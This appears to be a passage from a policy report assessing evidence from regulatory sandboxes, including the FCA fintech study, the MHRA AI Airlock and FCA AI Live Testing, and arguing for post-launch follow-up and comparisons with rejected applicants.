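The FCA opened its original sandbox for financial technology firms in 2016, and economists have since studied its effects. Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020) examined whether taking part helped firms raise money in *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox*. They compared participants with similar firms that never entered, and firms in earlier cohorts with firms that entered later.

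After entering a sandbox, participants raised about 15% more capital than the comparison firms, and their probability of raising any capital rose by 50% in relative terms. For example, if 10% of comparison firms raised capital in a given period, about 15% of participants would have done so. The researchers attribute the effect to investors knowing more about the firms and to lower regulatory costs or uncertainty. A later version of the study also found that participants were more likely to survive and to file patents.

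Comparing earlier cohorts with later ones makes the result more convincing. The FCA chooses its participants, and a firm that impresses a regulator might have impressed investors anyway. Matching firms on recorded traits can't fully remove this problem, because assessors may notice things that aren't in the records. Firms in later cohorts had passed the same kind of selection, so they are a fairer comparison. They may still have differed from the earlier firms, for example by applying at a different stage of growth.

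The result doesn't show that the firms' products were safer. Investors may have learned that a product was good, or may have treated admission to the sandbox as an endorsement. The Datasphere Initiative reports that acceptance can serve as outside validation and make a start-up more attractive to investors. If investors did treat admission as an endorsement, some of the extra money could have come at the expense of equally good firms outside the sandbox. A firm can also survive for years while its product serves some customers badly.

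The study is a poor basis for predictions about AI agents. The firms it covered sold financial products in the late 2010s, and the main uncertainty about many of them was whether regulators would authorise them. An agent that makes payments also brings uncertainty about what it will do, which a regulator's approval doesn't resolve.

### Success without a count of harm

Regulators tend to measure what they can observe while a programme is running. The MHRA, for example, hired a research agency, Woodnewton, to evaluate the Airlock independently. Through interviews, observation and surveys, Woodnewton found that participants were highly satisfied and valued open discussion with the regulator. Their most consistent complaint was that the work had not yet produced clear guidance. Technical experts also thought the testing period should have been six to twelve months.

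Participants' satisfaction matters because the programme depends on volunteers, but a company may be pleased with a sandbox that was too easy on it. Demand is also limited as evidence. The FCA (2026) reports that applications to its Regulatory Sandbox and Innovation Pathways rose by 49% in a year, which shows that firms expect to benefit, but not whether their customers will.

Legal clarity is a better measure, and the Airlock made some progress on it. It identified gaps in the rules on updating AI devices and on keeping them within their stated purpose, and recommended new guidance on both. While the MHRA was preparing its report, a draft regulation appeared with formal provisions for changes agreed in advance, though the MHRA doesn't claim that the Airlock caused this. Clearer rules can reduce harm, but checking whether they do requires following the products after launch.

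None of the accounts of these four programmes follows a company past the end of its test. Such follow-up would be early, since the first Supercharged cohort finished only in January 2026 and the Airlock's firms completed their analysis in the spring. Some of the products may never reach customers. But regulators need to arrange follow-up before firms leave, because firms have little reason to report their failures to the sandbox team afterwards.

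The samples are also small. Even if all 22 firms in the first Supercharged cohort launched their products and none had a serious failure within two years, the true rate of serious failure among such firms could still be as high as 13% (95% upper confidence bound). For the Airlock's seven products, the bound would be about 35%. Regulators would have to combine results from many programmes to learn much, which requires agreeing on what counts as a serious failure.

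Regulators already have a possible comparison group in the applicants they turned down. About 110 applicants were rejected from the first Supercharged cohort and 178 from the second. A regulator could compare later complaints, product withdrawals and enforcement cases between firms that only just missed a place and firms that only just got in. When several applicants are equally good, it could draw lots for the last places to make the comparison fairer. It would also need to count each firm's customers, because a successful firm with a million users will receive more complaints than a failed one with fifty.

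Utah's prescription pilots are closer to what is needed because physicians review decisions that affect real patients. But these pilots, too, need follow-up to catch side effects that appear later.

The FCA's AI Live Testing could soon provide better evidence from finance. Its second cohort began testing in April 2026 and finishes by the end of the year, and an evaluation report is expected in the first quarter of 2027 (FF News, 2026). The most useful figures in it would be how many customers the systems affected, how many errors reached them and how long the firms took to notice.
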